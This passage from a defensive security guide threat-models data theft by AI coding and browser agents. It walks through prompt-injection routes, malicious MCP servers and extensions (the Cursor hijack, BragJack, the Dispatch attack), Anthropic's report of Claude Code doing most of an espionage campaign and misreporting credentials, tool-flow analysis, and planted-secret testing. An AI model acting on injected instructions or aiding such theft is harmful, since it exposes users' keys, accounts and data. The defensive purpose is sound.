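In Trail of Bits' threat model, stolen data passes through the chat context. But an agent with a terminal can run a command that copies a file to an outside server without the language model reading it, so a check that looks only at the model's context would miss the theft. The diagram therefore needs direct arrows between the repository, the terminal, the application and the internet.

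The repository also keeps text after a session ends. A misled agent could write an attacker's instructions into a project file, where it would read them in the next session. Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent start a new session with an empty context, but that offers little protection if nobody checks the files the agent changed in the earlier one.

### Authors, commenters and malicious tools

An attacker who writes a web page controls all of its text, forms and scripts, but the developer can stop this attacker by blocking the site. An attacker who posts on a trusted site controls much less, perhaps one message or review, but the developer may need that site for work and so may be unable to block it. Trail of Bits' example of this second kind of attack is a malicious Instagram message, and the company warns that Slack, GitHub and Wikipedia also display content from other users.

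Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes a similar demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. With an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, an attacker could use five AI browser products against their users without a click from the victim. A team should therefore record who can add content to each permitted site, as well as whether the team trusts the site's owner.

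A malicious MCP server can steal credentials without misleading the model. Munis's *MCP Hijacking of Cursor’s New Browser* describes a demonstration by the security company Knostic. A developer installed a local MCP server and enabled it in Cursor. When Cursor asked the server for its list of tools, the server changed the program files behind Cursor's built-in browser. After a restart, every tab in that browser ran the attacker's code, which replaced login pages with a fake one and sent the victim's credentials to a remote server.

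Cursor did not check whether anyone had altered these files, although VS Code, the editor it is built on, checks its own. The more general problem is that a local MCP server runs with the developer's permissions. Munis recommends reviewing a server's code before installing it and avoiding modes that run tools automatically. Knostic sells a product for this problem, but a team can also reduce the risk by running each server in a sandbox that can't change the editor.

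Browser extensions can also hijack an AI agent. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports on BragJack, a set of attacks that the company Forever Security demonstrated against Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each product, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as `perplexity.ai` for Comet. Extensions can't normally command that part directly, but they can change web pages, so Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there.

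The extension needed two common permissions, one to change pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. Ad blockers use the first, so a user would have little reason to be suspicious. The effects varied by product:

| Product | What the extension could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone | Google fixed it in January 2026 |
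| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, and take screenshots | No public vulnerability number |
| Edge | Control the agent | Microsoft fixed it in July 2026 |
| Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No public vulnerability number |

Nobody has reported real attacks using BragJack, and the victim must already have the malicious extension installed. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. However, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports another flaw that let any other extension take over Claude's extension. A browser profile with no other extensions would have stopped BragJack, but a list of permitted sites would not have, because the commands came from the AI company's own page.

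### When the user is the attacker

Some users use agents to attack other people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The group connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools through MCP servers, one of which provided browser automation.

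Claude used its tools, including the browser, to catalogue the targets' systems, examine how they handled logins and look for weaknesses. According to the report, Claude carried out the theft by logging in to databases with stolen credentials and extracting data, which it sorted by value. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers use browser tools for reconnaissance, but not that the stolen data left through the browser.

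The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved major steps such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

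Controls that protect the user don't help when the user is the one stealing data. The attacker will approve every request and add the victim's site to the allowlist. A clean browser profile protects the attacker's own accounts, and SPIDES would let the attacker read anything the agent found. Training against prompt injection doesn't help either, because it teaches the model to follow the user's instructions instead of the page's.

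The company that runs the model can still intervene. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Because the individual tasks looked harmless, a classifier has to detect patterns across many of them, such as the number of targets or sustained rates of several operations per second. Legitimate security testers produce similar patterns, so the classifier will flag some of them and miss some attackers.

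A team that hosts the agent's browser could also require users to prove that they control a site, for example by placing a particular file on it, before the agent tests it for weaknesses. This requirement is harder to enforce when the browser runs on the user's computer, because a dishonest user can replace the browser.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the espionage group's methods have since spread to every class of attacker in its investigations, from state services to lone individuals. One suspected Russian espionage group used browsers without visible windows to link itself to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an extra device. It then exported their conversations in bulk and suppressed read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice.

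Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. This supports looking for patterns across sessions. But the analysis covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many others avoided detection.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data by mistake. It might attach a screenshot of a display bug to a public pull request without noticing a customer's name in the corner. A detector for malicious instructions would not catch this leak because no such instructions are involved, and SPIDES allows the post if the agent has read no untrusted text. Using invented test data and limiting where the agent can post both help prevent such mistakes.

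The product itself may leak data. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* describes a study in which researchers decrypted the traffic of AI browser extensions. Several sent page contents to their own servers and to outside trackers, and one, Merlin, transmitted banking details and health records. A team should include its own logs, crash reports and usage statistics in the threat model, because screenshots from a test can easily end up in all three.

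### Local services and other agents

Developers' computers often run services that other programs on the same machine can use without a password. Suppose one of these is a database viewer at `http://localhost:8081`. The same-origin policy normally stops a web page's scripts from reading it, but an agent that follows instructions on the page could open the viewer, read the records and type them into a form. Permission to open an application on port 3000 should therefore not extend to every port on `localhost`.

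A service that can send instructions to another agent is more dangerous than a database viewer. *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman of Forever Security, describes an attack through Claude Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. The desktop agent can open local files and run commands. Weizman found that any person or program with control of a logged-in `claude.ai` page, including a browser extension, could use Dispatch.

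The demonstration used four prepared prompts and automatic clicks on the "Allow" buttons. When Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, the extension sent a reassuring message in the user's name. Claude then installed the package, which opened the Calculator program to prove that it could run code. The browser and the desktop agent could be on different computers, so an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account.

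Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. Anthropic said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. According to Weizman, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine.

A browser signed in to an AI service may therefore have a route to the terminal. The demonstration required a malicious extension. A browser agent misled by a web page could in principle type the same prompts into the same site, but the demonstration doesn't show how often that would work. Keeping the AI service's login out of the test browser closes the route in both cases.

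Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) examined the local connection between Claude Desktop and its browser. An attacker who already controlled the computer could show the agent tabs that didn't exist and replace its tools' results, which could make a failed test look like a success. But such an attacker can usually steal the developer's files without the agent, so most teams should deal with malicious pages and local services first.

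### Why tools need assessing together

Two tools that are safe separately can become dangerous when an agent has both. For example, Embrace The Red combined a file reader and a page-fetching tool to leak a key from Antigravity.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Playwright's 24 always-on functions alone form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. It is much easier to note which flows each function allows and then combine the results for the whole session:

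```
flows(session) = flows(tool 1) ∪ flows(tool 2) ∪ ... ∪ flows(tool n)
```

The symbol ∪ means the session allows every flow that any of its tools allows. If the combined set contains injection, context in, and context out, the session has Willison's lethal trifecta. An accidental leak requires only context in and context out.

| Feature | Injection | Context in | Context out |
|---|---|---|---|
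| File reader | If outsiders contribute files | Yes | No |
| Documentation fetcher | Yes | No | Yes |
| Browser limited to an isolated application with invented data | If the data includes hostile text | No | No |
| Chat window that loads outside images | No | No | Yes |

With these four features, removing the documentation fetcher would not be enough. An instruction in a contributed file could still make the agent read a key and display an image with an address containing the key. A chat window's image display isn't listed as a tool, so a team that examined only the tools would miss this route.

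Assessing the tools of an agent and its subagents as one set can overstate the danger. If a subagent reads the web in its own context and can return only a number or a date, it can't easily pass on an attacker's instructions, so the team can assess it separately. Trail of Bits also recommends replacing broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool only for Gmail. Narrow tools make rules easier to write, but an agent that has all of them still has every data flow they allow.

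### A worked example: adding a payment service

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add card payments to an online shop and test the checkout page. The agent follows a guide on the payment company's website, where readers can leave comments. The project folder contains a payment key in a `.env` file. The shop runs at `http://localhost:3000`, and a database viewer runs at `http://localhost:8081`.

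The agent needs to read the guide, install a package, edit the code, start the shop and contact the payment company's test service. It doesn't need real customers or a key that can move real money. The team therefore begins by replacing both, then fills in a table like this one:

| Asset | Entry point | Route out | Control | What remains if the control fails | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Hidden text in the guide | Terminal command or page address | One network limit for the terminal, browser and shop | The thief gets a test key that moves no money | Put a fake key in `.env` and try to send it to an outside server |
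| Source code | Comment under the guide | Package published on a permitted registry | Allow downloads but not uploads | The thief gets the code, but no keys | Try to upload a file containing a unique phrase |
| Customer records | Comment under the guide | Database viewer, then an outside form | Limit local browsing to port 3000 | The thief gets invented records | Put a dummy page on port 8081 and log any visit |
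| Developer's accounts | Comment that links to a consent screen | Outside application that collects data later | Separate profile with no personal logins | The thief gets a test account, if one is signed in | Check that the developer's usual sites show a login page |
| Checkout details | None, because the leak is accidental | Error report to a monitoring company | Replace the monitoring service with a local stand-in | The company gets invented names and cards | Enter a unique name and search outgoing reports for it |
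| Developer's passwords | Malicious MCP server | Fake login page | Sandbox that can't change the editor | The thief gets any password typed into the fake page | Have a dummy server try to change a harmless editor file |
| Future customers' data | Sample code in the guide | Shop's server after release | Review every new outside address | The thief gets real data unless the live server has its own network limit | Add an unknown test address and see whether the review stops it |

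The payment key is difficult to hide because the shop's server needs it. Blocking the agent from reading `.env` would not be enough, since the agent can edit the server's code to print the key. It would be safer to keep the key in a small proxy outside the sandbox. The shop sends its payment requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them only to the payment company's test service. A misled agent could still order unwanted test refunds, but it could not copy the key.

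The fifth column shows where the team has only one layer of protection. Losing a test key or a made-up customer's data does little harm. Source code has no harmless substitute because the agent has to work on it, so the team should give the agent only the repositories it needs and test the upload limit with extra care. A failure in the row for future customers is even worse because it exposes real data long after the agent has finished.

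Controls in different rows can also fail together. If the network rules are in the project folder, a misled agent could edit them and open the routes in several rows. The team should keep those rules, and any list of approved addresses, where the agent can't edit them.

### Testing with planted secrets

A planted secret is a worthless value that looks real and has no legitimate reason to leave the system. Odson and Morris used one in their attack on Antigravity. For the shop, the team could put a fake key in `.env`, a unique name in the database and another unique value in the source code. If one appears outside the system, the team knows where the leak began. The values should have a realistic format, because a model might treat a key called `FAKE_KEY` differently from a real one.

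Before relying on the test, the team should turn the controls off and manually send each secret to its own outside server. If the secret doesn't appear in that server's log, the monitoring is broken, and a later test without an alarm wouldn't show that the secrets are safe.

The next test should bypass the model. A script makes the same tool calls a completely misled agent would make: it opens the attacker's address, looks up an invented domain name, runs a terminal command that contacts the server, displays an outside image and submits the shop's form. This shows whether the controls work even if the model fails. Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate in a similar way. If a team tests only with a real model, it may not notice a broken network limit because the model may refuse the attack.

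The team can then put malicious text in a copy of the guide and run the whole job with the real agent. These runs measure how the model, detectors and approvals work together, but they need many repetitions. If an attack never succeeds in 30 independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level:

```
1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095
```

If the attack fails in all 300 runs, the upper limit on its success rate falls to about 1%. Both figures apply only to that attack, and a differently worded one could succeed much more often.

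Searching outgoing traffic for the exact secret will miss encoded or split copies. In a closed test, it is safer to treat every connection to an unlisted destination, and every domain-name lookup, as a failure regardless of its content. This doesn't catch leaks through permitted sites, so the team also has to check the accounts, posts and packages the agent could have created there.

Another kind of planted secret is a login for an empty account that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The alarm works no matter how the thief encoded the password, and a team can leave the login in place after the tests. But the team gets no warning if the thief never tries the login.

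Teams should repeat the scripted tests after every update to the agent, editor or browser. Google changed Antigravity's recommended permissions more than once within a year, so a result from one version may not apply to the next.

### Guidance from OWASP, NIST and Chrome

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten categories include goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply chain vulnerabilities (Giskard, 2025). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says that both goal hijack and tool misuse can lead to exfiltration.

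The OWASP list covers most of the entries in the shop's table. The hidden text in the guide is a goal hijack, the malicious MCP server is a supply chain problem, and instructions left in a project file resemble what OWASP calls memory and context poisoning. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For the shop, that means letting the agent make test payments but not live ones.

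A list of risks is useful for checking for gaps, but it doesn't show which of a team's own tools together could let data out. None of the ten category names refers specifically to a dishonest user or an accidental leak, so a team that works down the list by name could easily overlook both.

NIST, the US standards agency, is writing more detailed guidance based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted to a particular use. The concept paper, from August 2025, proposed overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems, among other uses. NIST invited comments until 13 February 2026 on an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and doesn't operate a browser.

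The concept paper is a plan for choosing controls, so it doesn't require a product team to do anything. It could become more useful than OWASP's list for companies that have to show auditors which controls they use. A team would still need its own diagram of zones and flows to decide where each control belongs.

The most specific advice for browser agents comes from Chrome for Developers (2026), in guidance for agents that use WebMCP, the interface through which web pages offer tools. It recommends these fixed limits:

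- Reject tool responses that exceed a set length, because longer untrusted text gives an attacker more room.
- Restrict the agent to origins relevant to the user's task.
- Ask the user to confirm actions, and assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly say otherwise.

This last recommendation has a weakness when the page itself is malicious, because the page's author writes each tool's description and can mark a tool as read-only when it isn't. Even a tool that changes nothing can receive a stolen key as an input. A team should therefore accept read-only labels only from sites it trusts, and always check what the agent sends to the tool.

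Chrome's guidance also recommends spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. Developers can put tags around the text or encode it in Base64, which makes it about 33% longer. Encoding prevents an attacker from using a fake closing tag to end the marked section early. But the model still has to decode and read the attacker's instructions, so it may still follow them. The guidance therefore classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defence and recommends classifiers and a separate critic model as well.

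Chrome advises developers to test regularly for data theft and to watch for unusual behaviour after release. Planted secrets are useful for this. The guidance applies to agents that run in browser extensions or inside web pages, and does not cover the terminal, the repository or the server behind a tested application. The shop's team could follow all of Chrome's advice and still lose the payment key through a terminal command.
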